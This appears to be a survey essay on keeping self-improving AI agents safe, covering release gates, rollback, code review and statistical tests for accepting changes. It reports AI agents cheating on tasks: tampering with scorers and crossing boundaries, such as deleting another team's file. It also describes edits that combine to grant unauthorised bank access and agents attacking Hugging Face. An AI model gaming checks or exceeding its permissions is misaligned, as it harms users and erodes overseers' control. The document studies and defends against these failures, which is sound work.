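In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports the rates for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
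|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. The definition of cheating covers crossing a boundary as well as tampering with a scorer. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

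The scenarios aren't self-improvement loops, so the rates may not carry over. If they did, even the best model, which cheated 0.8% of the time, would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a night of 100 independent experiments. A greedy rule would be especially likely to keep that experiment, because cheating tends to produce high scores. Choosing a model that rarely cheats leaves less for the other safeguards to catch, but they are still needed.

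### Edits that are unsafe only in combination

Two edits can each pass all of these checks and still cause a problem together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. One edit, to an agent's prompt, adds Bob to a group of authorised people. Another, to the agent's memory, adds a bank account to the list of accounts that the group may use. Neither edit alone lets Bob use the new account, but together they do, although nobody decided that he should have access.

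To find out how often this happens, the researchers took non-malicious edits that existing self-improvement methods had made to memory, prompts, reusable skills and tools. For each pair of edits, they ran the agent four times: with neither edit, with each edit alone and with both. A pair was eligible only if the first three versions were safe and the agent could still do its task with each edit alone.

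| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

In total, pairs of edits caused 43 failures. In another 18 cases, three edits were unsafe together although each edit and each pair was safe. The failure rates vary too much between benchmarks to predict how often a deployed system would fail, and all the experiments used one model, Qwen3-32B. The experiments do show that approving each edit separately doesn't make the combined system safe.

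The risk is most direct when a team tests several edits against the same incumbent and then merges all that pass, because nobody has tested the merged version. A greedy loop avoids this mistake, since each candidate already contains every earlier accepted edit. But its tests must still trigger the dangerous combination to catch it. If no test has Bob asking for money from the new account, the second edit passes even with the first in place.

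Testing every combination of stored items quickly becomes impractical as the number of items grows. If three components each store n items, there are 3n² + n³ combinations that draw on at least two components. That is 1,300 combinations with 10 items in each component and just over a million with 100. Adding one item to a component creates 120 new combinations in the smaller system and 10,200 in the larger one.

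Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore propose a monitor that works while the agent is running. It keeps a map of items that might interact dangerously, updates only the affected part after each edit, and checks a combination just before the agent acts on it. In their experiments, the failure rate with the monitor was at most 1.27% on each benchmark, and the monitor checked 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions. A language model helps select the combinations for the map, so the monitor can miss some. Like the evaluator, the monitor also needs to be outside the code that the agent may edit.

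## Human review, staged release and rollback

Offline tests run a change on stored data and isolated machines, so they can miss faults that appear only when the changed system runs with live users, other software and new data. Companies therefore often release a change in stages and keep the old version ready to restore. The practice is older than language-model agents, but some systems now apply it to changes made by agents.

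### From a passing score to full release

Suppose an agent at the spam-filter company has rewritten the filter, and the new version scores higher on validation data. The company handles a million emails a day.

The first step is code review, in which a reviewer checks whether the edit works as intended and whether other engineers can work with it. Tests often miss problems of both kinds. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review.

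The company then compares the new filter with the live one. TensorFlow Extended, Google's platform for machine learning pipelines, automated this step years before coding agents existed. It can check a newly trained model against fixed thresholds and against the model in production. It can also load the model into a test copy of the serving software, which catches models that score well but won't load because training and serving use different software versions. A model that fails these checks doesn't go live. The quality comparison still uses stored data, so the company might also send copies of incoming emails to the new filter without acting on its decisions.

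In a canary release, the new filter handles a small share of real traffic, say 1%, or 10,000 emails a day. If it crashes on one email in 2,000, the company will almost certainly see a crash on the first day. If it crashes on one in 100,000, the first day has a 90% chance of passing without a crash, yet at that rate the filter would crash about ten times a day after full release.

A canary release can show that the new version runs, but showing that it is better usually takes a larger experiment. In an A/B test, the company assigns users to the old or new filter at random and compares the two groups. A sudden wave of spam hits both groups alike, so it doesn't distort the comparison. The test also measures how users respond to the new filter, which stored data can't show.

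Detecting a small gain takes a lot of users, though. Suppose 20% of users report missed spam in a typical week and the new filter would cut that to 19%. The company needs about 25,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Online tests decide at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, uses agents to change its recommendation system and online tests to decide which changes to keep. *AgentX* (2026) describes a three-week deployment in which three automated workers produced 10 launchable changes from 374 ideas. The reported gains were 0.561% more time in the app and over 100 million yuan in annualised revenue.

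A change to the live system passes through several controls:

1. Automated checks compare the agent's code with the data fields and functions that really exist in the production system.
2. The new code sits behind a switch that is off by default, so adding it changes nothing for users.
3. A whitelist limits which parameters the agent may change.
4. The change runs on limited traffic for a minimum period, and the rollout halts if monitoring detects instability.
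5. A randomised test compares users with and without the change.

The first control deals with errors that a human reader can easily miss. Before Kuaishou added it, the agent could invent a plausibly named data field, and the code would look reasonable in context. *AgentX* warns that such code can pass a superficial review and still corrupt the live system's behaviour. Another typical fault is a correct scoring function that is never connected to the serving system, so it silently does nothing.

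The agents also test new model architectures offline, where Kuaishou requires more than a higher score. Before training, the agent must state how the change should work and which internal measurements would confirm it. One edit multiplied a signal x by tanh(Vx), where V is a set of trained weights. It raised AUC, the measure of ranking quality, by 0.0003, so a rule that accepts any increase would have adopted it. The system did not record a gain, because V started out so small that the output was close to zero and the new part couldn't learn. The agent then tried x(1 + tanh(Vx)), which leaves the signal nearly unchanged when Vx is near zero. This version learned properly and raised AUC by 0.0022.

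In the online test, the system keeps a change only if the gain on the main measure is statistically significant and exceeds a minimum size, and no other measure worsens unacceptably. When it has enough history, it subtracts the part of each user's behaviour that their earlier behaviour predicts, a method called CUPED. If the correlation between earlier and later behaviour is 0.7, this roughly halves the number of users the test needs.

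A change that severely worsens another metric is blocked. One that moderately worsens it goes to human reviewers, who may still allow it if the benefit is large enough. This avoids rejecting good changes because of noise, but the safeguard's strength then depends on how readily reviewers grant exceptions.

A/B test results are much better evidence than a validation score because they come from people who use the product, but they still have limits. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless change, testing 100 useless changes will lead to about five launches. The system can also extend an inconclusive test, which raises that risk unless the analysis accounts for the extra look at the data. An A/B test can measure whether people spend more time in the app, but not whether the extra time is good for them.

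### MOSS asks the user

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a system that rewrites the source code of a deployed AI assistant. They tried it on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through Slack, Discord and other channels. MOSS collects conversations in which the assistant did badly and tries to fix those particular failures:

1. A coding agent diagnoses the failures, plans a fix and writes it. Separate calls to a coding agent review the plan and the code.
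2. Temporary, isolated copies of the new version retry the failed tasks several times each.
3. If the results are good enough, MOSS notifies the user and waits. The user can read the plan, the edits and the scores before approving the update.
4. A program outside the assistant installs the new version and checks it every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. Three passes in a row confirm the update. Otherwise, the program restores the last version known to work.

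In MOSS, AI writes and reviews the code, and a person approves the release. There is no canary stage because the assistant runs as a single copy, tied to the user's conversations, memory and credentials. Splitting traffic between two versions would mean moving that data or tying each conversation to one version. The user therefore gets the whole change at once, so approval and rollback matter more.

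The health checks test whether the assistant is running and responding, but not whether its answers are right. The assistant can also pass three checks within about 15 seconds, so a fault that appears an hour later won't trigger an automatic rollback.

In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, one round of changes by MOSS raised the average score on four business-audit tasks from 0.25 to 0.61. They used the same four tasks to guide the fix and to measure the result. The experiment shows that MOSS can repair chosen failures, but it provides no evidence on whether users would spot a bad update, because the test set-up approved the update automatically.

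One part of the fix stops the assistant from combining several lookups in a single command. That helped on these tasks, but it could hinder the assistant on others where the combined command worked. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, takes up this problem. It splits the effect of an update into its effect on tasks the agent used to fail and its effect on tasks it used to complete.

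Suppose an assistant fails 10% of its tasks and an update fixes half of them, a gain of 5 percentage points. If the update also breaks 6% of the tasks that used to work, the assistant loses 5.4 points and ends up slightly worse. The update would still pass the replay of failed tasks and the health checks. The later paper therefore proposes also testing a sample of previously successful tasks.

### What rollback cannot undo

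Rollback restores the old program but doesn't reverse what the new one did. If a new spam filter deleted genuine emails, reinstalling the old filter won't bring them back. Rollback also can't retrieve private data that the new version sent to someone else.

Rolling back an update can leave false information in memory. MOSS keeps the assistant's memory outside the part that it replaces, so that the user doesn't lose anything in an update. The memory therefore also survives a rollback, and if the new version has saved a false note, the old version will read it. Restoring a backup of the memory would remove the note, along with any useful work saved since the backup.

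Systems that learn from their own history have a similar problem. Kuaishou's agents use records of past experiments to propose new ones. If a faulty test made a harmful change look good, withdrawing the change leaves the misleading record in place until someone corrects it. The spam-filter company would also have to correct any user reports it collected while a bad filter was running and later used as training data.

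Rollback also gets harder with time. If version 5 contains a fault and versions 6 to 9 build on it, the company can discard all five or remove the faulty edit from version 9. The second option preserves more work but creates a combination of edits that nobody has tested.

A laboratory can stop a whole line of work, which limits further harm but cannot undo harm already done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

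In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

### Who writes, reviews and approves

Companies publish far more about how their code is written than about how it is reviewed or approved. These are separate jobs, so figures for AI-written code don't measure how much code goes unreviewed, though the two are easy to confuse.

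| System or company | Who writes changes | Who reviews them | Who approves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou's AgentX | Agents | Automated checks and people | An online test, with people deciding doubtful cases |
| MOSS | A coding agent | Separate calls to a coding agent | The user, but automatic in the reported experiment |
| Anthropic | Mostly Claude | Claude and people | Share approved by a person not published |
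| OpenAI | Researchers and agents | No figures in the September report | People decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system |

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code it merged into production in May 2026. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative, partly because its attribution method misses some of Claude's lines. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier 90% claim, from 2025.

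Anthropic says its engineers direct Claude's work and review it alongside the automated reviewer. The company doesn't publish how many changes a person reads in full, how often reviewers reject one, or whether a change can merge with the automated reviewer's approval alone.

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

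OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), which also covers the report, notes that OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development.

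The success rate without help was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. That is a good reason to keep people closely involved in serving code, where a fault can reach users directly. These figures don't measure how much review remains, because work completed without help may still be reviewed before release.

METR, an outside investigator, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

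*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have helped resolve an apparent conflict. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, while METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Automated review may be taking over some of the work, or people may be spending less time on each change. These explanations would have different implications for safety, and the public evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

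### Can reviewers keep up?

The best argument for human review is that people catch problems that other checks miss. METR's agent wrote code that passed tests but that reviewers wouldn't accept, and OpenAI's researchers had to step in to save many of the tasks that eventually succeeded. A person can also notice that a change solves the wrong problem, even when every metric has improved. If the tests and the evaluator both miss a fault, review may be the last chance to find it before it affects users.

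The main argument against human review is the volume of code. By Anthropic's count, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who used to review code for an hour a day would need eight hours to read eight times as much at the same speed. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code overstate the growth in useful work, but reviewers still have to read the extra lines.

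Kuaishou scores its agents' code partly on whether a person had to intervene, and any intervention counts as a failure on that criterion. This is a reasonable way to measure automation, but using it as a target could discourage people from stepping in when they should.

Automated reviewers can read everything, but they miss many bugs. In Anthropic's retrospective analysis, Claude caught a third of past claude.ai bugs. The company's engineers had missed these, so automated review is a real improvement. But if the amount of code grew eightfold, while the rate of such bugs per line and the care people took in review stayed the same, about 5.3 times as many bugs would reach production as before, even with a third of them removed.

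The figure of a third may not hold for today's code either. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the faulty code, but Claude now writes most of the code it reviews, and a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. The analysis also doesn't include a false alarm rate, which determines how much work the automated reviewer leaves for people.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's code is getting better. Its staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less often for a year, and many now consider Claude's code about as good as human-written code. But they could be making fewer corrections because the code is better or because they are reading it less carefully. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by planting known bugs in proposed changes and counting how many the reviewers find.

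The argument that automated changes are too numerous for people to review applies most strongly to reading every line. A company makes far fewer decisions about releasing a model, changing an evaluator or widening an agent's permissions, so people can still examine those closely. Limited review time is probably best spent on those decisions and on code whose effects rollback can't reverse.

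## Testing a single proposed change

An A/B test can quantify the risk of adopting a useless change, but it needs live users. A company can often get a similar estimate before release if it decides by running a statistical test on results from stored examples or repeated training runs, rather than just comparing two scores.

### Counting only the disagreements

Suppose the spam-filter company runs its old filter and a proposed new one on the same 1,500 emails.

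| | Old filter right | Old filter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New filter right | 1,400 | 30 |
| New filter wrong | 20 | 50 |

The new filter scores 95.3% and the old one 94.7%. The 1,450 emails on which both are right or both are wrong give no information about which filter is better. Of the other 50, the new filter classifies 30 correctly and the old one 20. If the filters were equally accurate, each would be as likely as the other to be right on any of these 50 emails, like the toss of a fair coin. Fifty tosses give 30 or more heads about 10% of the time, so a company that accepts a 5% risk of adopting a filter that is no better would not adopt the new one unless it was right on at least 32 of the 50.

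If the new filter really wins 60% of the disagreements, the company needs about 150 disagreements for an 80% chance of passing the test. At this rate of disagreement, getting that many takes about 4,600 emails.

Language models also add noise, because the same prompt can produce different answers. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) notes that two runs of an unchanged model disagree on some answers, even with the same random seeds. A single changed answer therefore doesn't show what an edit did. This noise makes real improvements harder for the test to detect, but it doesn't raise the risk of a false acceptance, because an edit with no effect is as likely to turn a wrong answer right as a right answer wrong.

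The 5% figure holds only if the company fixes the number of emails beforehand and runs the test once. If it repeats the test after every email and stops at the first pass, the risk of passing a worthless change grows with each test. With enough emails, such a change will almost certainly pass at some point. Fixing the number in advance is inconvenient when each example requires a long agent run, because stopping early in clear cases would save a lot of computing.

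### A bet that can stop at any time

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes an acceptance rule for self-changing agents that stays valid whenever one stops. It goes through the examples one at a time and skips those where the candidate and the incumbent are both right or both wrong. For the rest it keeps a running total, which works like a gambler's wealth:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. If only the candidate is right, multiply the wealth by 1.5.
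3. If only the incumbent is right, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Adopt the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the examples run out first, keep the incumbent.

The gambler stakes half the current wealth on the candidate each time. A worthless candidate wins at most half of these bets, so the wealth changes on average by a factor of at most

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

This means that the expected wealth can't grow, however the earlier bets turned out.

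The 5% limit follows from this. Let p be the probability that a worthless candidate ever reaches 20, and suppose the gambler stops betting at that point. The average final wealth is at most 1, because no bet raises the average. Cases that reach 20 contribute at least 20p to that average, and the others contribute at least zero. So 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 5%. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds for any number of examples, so the company can check after every one. For a 1% risk, the threshold would be 100. Statisticians call a running total of this kind an e-process.

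| Losses | Wins needed to reach 20 | Wealth at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 11 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 16 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 24.7 |

Eight straight wins are enough, while seven leave the wealth at 17.1.

Being able to stop at any time makes small improvements harder to detect. In the spam example, 30 wins and 20 losses leave a wealth of 0.18. Even 32 wins and 18 losses, which would pass the fixed test, leave only 1.6. Recovering from one loss takes about 1.7 wins, so the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but it will probably never pass this test, however many examples the test uses.

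A smaller stake lowers that bar but slows the test. With a stake of one fifth, the wealth tends to grow once the candidate wins more than 55% of comparisons, but an unbeaten candidate needs 17 wins instead of eight. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a rewritten version of their 2025 SGM paper, divides the starting wealth between several stakes and adds up the results. The total still can't grow on average for a worthless candidate, as long as the division is fixed in advance. Picking the most successful stake afterwards would break this guarantee. The paper also calculates that, with a stake of one fifth and up to 512 comparisons, a candidate that wins 55% of them has a 29% chance of adoption.

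### PACE's experiments

ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models stayed fixed, and a separate language model proposed one edit to their prompt in each round. The acceptance rule used the same 40 school maths problems throughout a run. ZayxShawn then audited each adopted edit on another 120 problems that the rule did not use. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on the audit problems did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

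In one experiment, the prompt began with a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, real improvement. ZayxShawn ran this five times per model, leaving out the smallest model, which couldn't solve the problems even without the instruction.

| Model | Rule | Changes adopted per run | False | Harmful | Accuracy gain, in points (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 ± 3 |
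| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 ± 4 |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 ± 30 |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 ± 4 |

A paired test with a fixed number of examples did as well as PACE on both models, so most of the benefit seems to come from using a proper test, while stopping early mainly saves computing. PACE needed about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. None of the five acceptances was false, but a sample this small is compatible with a true false-acceptance rate as high as 45%. The support for the 5% limit therefore comes from the proof rather than from this experiment.

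With a milder harmful instruction, greedy acceptance achieved the full 18-point gain available and PACE achieved 14 points, but 17% of greedy acceptance's acceptances were false. Eight wins are 20% of the 40 problems, so a gain of this size is close to the smallest that one pass through them can detect.

In the other experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false according to the audit. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The middle one lost 3.1 points on average, which could be chance. The largest lost no accuracy, although all its changes were false according to the audit, so many false acceptances are useless rather than harmful. Over three runs per model, PACE adopted one change with each of the two smaller models and none with the largest.

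The problem also occurs beyond these small, old models. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) examined automatically optimized skills, which are reusable instructions for an agent. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, seven of the nine optimized skills differed in performance from the starting version by less than the starting version varied between runs. The other two performed worse.

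### How far the guarantee reaches

PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a long run needs an error budget as well.

The proof also assumes that a worthless candidate wins at most half of the disagreements. This can fail when the same 40 problems help shape later candidates. If an agent added to its prompt the answers to eight problems it had been getting wrong, it could win eight bets in a row without being any better at new problems. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover this kind of reuse, and relies on experiments to show that it does little harm. Those experiments covered only prompt edits, with one family of models and one proposer. An agent that edits code has many more ways to overfit to the 40 problems.

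Wu and colleagues use a stricter procedure. They freeze the candidate before drawing test examples at random from a separate pool. They can reuse the pool for the next candidate, with new random draws, but the certificate then covers only accuracy on that pool, not on examples in general. A candidate that had memorised the pool would pass with a correct certificate, even if it performed poorly on other examples.

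The measured gain of a change that passes the test tends to be too high, because lucky candidates pass more often. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, studied contests in which people and AI agents take turns improving a shared program. In one of their simulations, the measured gains of the accepted changes totaled more than twice the true gains. A company that wants to know how much a change helped should measure it again on fresh data.

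### A better model or a better way of training

The tests described so far compare two frozen models or agents on a set of examples. AutoML systems often instead adopt choices that will be used to train other models, such as a learning rate, an architecture or a training program. Wu and colleagues distinguish the two cases.

| What the system adopts | One observation | What the certificate covers |
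|---|---|---|
| A frozen model | Both models' scores on a newly drawn example | Average score on examples of that kind |
| A training procedure | The scores from one new training run of each procedure | Average score over random training runs on the same data |

Their own main experiment certified a frozen model. They trained an image classifier for 90 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1, then continued three copies for 20 more passes at rates of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. The copy trained at 0.01 did best on the development images, so they compared it with the original on 25,000 random draws from the test pool. Only the new model classified 3,941 of the draws correctly, and only the original classified another 954 correctly, so the system adopted the new model. In the next round, the best copy gained 0.43 points on the development images, but the corresponding counts on the test draws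 were 401 and 405, so the system rejected it.

The evidence for the first change is overwhelming, but it supports only a narrow claim. On separate audit images, the adopted copy was 12.0 points more accurate than the original. The copy that kept training at the old learning rate gained 3.4 points, so some of the certified gain came from extra training. The experiment also used only one random seed, so it doesn't show that lowering the learning rate at that stage generally helps.

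A large test set can make this confusion worse. Suppose two learning rates are equally good on average, but the quality of each trained filter varies slightly with its seed. The company trains one filter at each rate and compares them on millions of emails. The test will almost certainly identify the better filter. Half the time, that will be the one trained at the new rate, and the company will conclude that the new rate is an improvement. Training more filters at each rate can correct this error, but testing the same two on more emails can't.

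Zanolini and Le observed the same effect in a version of autoresearch. They renamed a variable, which has no effect on training, and compared single training runs with and without the new name. The renamed version did better in eight of 20 comparisons.

The noise between training runs can be larger than the noise from a limited test set. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found it to be about twice as large on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a self-improving detector of fake medical images scored 87.0 in its best run but averaged 79.3 over three runs, no better than a version that didn't learn.

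For AutoML, a certificate for the training procedure is usually more useful than one for a trained model. Autoresearch keeps a training script and DARTS keeps an architecture, but neither keeps the models it trained during the search. When a tool retrains the winning model on all the data, a certificate for the original model doesn't cover the retrained one. Testing a frozen model or prompt is enough when that exact model or prompt will be used.

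### What a procedure test costs

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the 25,000 comparisons took 31 seconds, while training one copy for 20 passes took about 23 minutes. Thirty pairs of these runs would take about 23 hours. Wu and colleagues don't count any of their earlier repeated-seed experiments as a validated change of procedure.

The betting test also works on training runs, but it needs at least eight pairs, or 16 runs. A test fixed in advance at five pairs can pass with five straight wins, which would happen only 3% of the time if the change were worthless. Both tests show only that the new procedure wins more often than it loses. A procedure that usually wins by a little but occasionally fails badly could pass even if its average score is lower than the old procedure's.

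Testing takes even longer if the procedure includes its own search for good settings, since a full test has to repeat the search every time. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that 100 repetitions took 1,070 hours with a new search each time, and 21 hours with a single search whose settings were reused. In the faster version, every run depends on the luck of that one search, so extra runs eventually stop helping. It came closer to the full version when the researchers varied all the other sources of randomness, such as the data split and the order of the examples, rather than only the starting weights.

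In simulations, a rule that compared one run of each procedure and required a gain typical of published improvements accepted about 10% of worthless changes and missed about 75% of worthwhile ones. A rule based on how often one procedure beat the other over 50 runs accepted about 5% of worthless changes and missed about 30% of worthwhile ones.

### Procedure tests in use

Some public contests already require statistical tests. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. The rules, in *modded nanogpt*, require enough training runs to show that the average loss is at most 3.28, at a significance level of 1%. According to *record submissions*, OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest requires entrants to show a minimum improvement over the current record at the same significance level, but waives the test for changes that only make the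 code faster. Prime Intellect reports that results must clear a statistical noise threshold in a speedrun track for optimisers, which AI agents also work on.

The repeated runs take a lot of computing, so contestants often screen ideas first. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) tried each idea once, which eliminated about a third, and tested most of the rest with eight runs.

These contests are close to being certifying procedures in regular use, but Zanolini and Le point out that speedrun contestants decide how many runs to make and which logs to submit. Someone who makes 20 runs and submits the best eight can pass without a real improvement. The organisers could prevent this by rerunning each entry with new seeds. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) builds a similar check into an automated loop. The system first measures how much the baseline varies between seeds, then accepts its best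 result only if the gain on new seeds clearly exceeds that variation.

Estimating noise from only a few runs can make a modification with no effect look significant. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) trained a baseline language model with three seeds and flagged modifications that scored more than two standard deviations from the baseline's average. Some modifications were trained only once. If the noise is normally distributed, three baseline runs are so few that this rule would flag a single-run modification about 23% of the time even if it had no effect, rather than the usual 5%. The researchers reduced this risk by using the largest of three noise estimates.

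The candidate may also be noisier than the baseline. One check that Zanolini and Le simulated averages three runs of each and accepts a useless change 16% of the time. If the candidate's runs vary twice as much as the baseline's, this rises to 26%. An agent that edits training code could easily cause such an increase in variation by accident.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a JPMorgan Chase system with a gate that tests changes to an agent's harness. The test remains valid whenever it is stopped, but the gate was left out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

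## Controlling errors over a long run of changes

The risk of accepting a worthless change grows with the number of changes tested. If an agent proposes 20 worthless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. With 100 worthless changes, a number that a system like autoresearch can try in a night, it is over 99%.

Statisticians mainly limit one of two error rates over a series of tests. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false acceptance in the series. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false acceptances among all acceptances. Suppose a system adopts 20 changes in every run and exactly one of them is worthless. Its familywise error rate is 100%, but its false discovery rate is 5%. A familywise limit makes sense when a single bad change could do lasting damage. It is harder to justify when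 a useless change does little harm and a missed improvement would be a serious loss.

### Bio-creep

Performance can also decline over a series of changes even when every test result is correct. Drug trials often test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. If every trial compares the new drug with the latest one to pass, many small permitted losses can add up to a large one. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether bio-creep could also affect medical prediction software that a manufacturer updates under an automatic approval rule.

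In their framework, an update is acceptable if it is better than the old model on at least one measure and not worse by more than the margin on any. For example, with a margin of five points, a model might start at 80% sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The first update lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25%. The second raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5 points. Both updates are acceptable, but together they reduce the model to 78.75% on both measures.

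Feng and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of proposals like these. In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the sensitivity of the model in use at the end.

| What the rule compares each new model with | Gradual decline | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it keeps the first model) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
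| The first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every model approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new model with the latest one led to bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing with the first model prevented most of that decline, but in the second simulation it let the manufacturer lose later gains. Only comparing with every approved model did well in both simulations.

That last rule also has an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds to 0.2. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. If the window covered the product's whole life, the budget would never recover, and the tests would become so strict that hardly any update could pass. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", after the usual symbol for a test's permitted error.

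Feng and colleagues also tried a rule that restores error budget whenever a new model clearly improves on an earlier benchmark. Both rules were slower than uncontrolled testing when every proposal was a large improvement. Average sensitivity in that simulation was 75.3% and 75.7% with the two rules, and 77.1% with a plain 5% test against the latest model.

The guarantees also hold only if the patient population is stable. In a simulation where the ranking of the models kept changing over time, the budgeted rule averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise notes that such procedures control errors only if the data come from the same distribution for the entire period. Feng and colleagues conclude that a fully automatic rule can't both control errors indefinitely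 and approve good updates quickly. They suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with an automatic rule handling the updates in between.

### One budget for a whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) of Wu and colleagues sets a familywise limit for the entire life of a self-changing system. It puts statistical tests in place of the proofs that the original Gödel machine requires, and it works with any proposer. Candidates first go through a quick screening. Those that look promising go on to a confirmation test on fresh data, and only this test can lead to adoption. The permitted error of the k-th confirmation test is

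α<sub>k</sub> = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)]

The first test has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a worthless candidate, the second at most 0.83% and the tenth at most 0.045%. By the theorem, the probability of ever adopting a change that doesn't improve the objective is at most 5%, however many changes the system tries.

The proof is short. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most of the terms in the sum cancel. After K tests, the total is

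0.05 × [1 − 1/(K + 1)]

which is always below 0.05. Later candidates may depend on everything the system learned from earlier tests, as long as each test respects its own limit given that history.

If the objective stays the same and the system installs the exact candidate it tested, then with at least 95% probability every new incumbent is better than the one before. This also rules out bio-creep, because each change has to be an improvement rather than just "not worse".

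### What the theorem assumes

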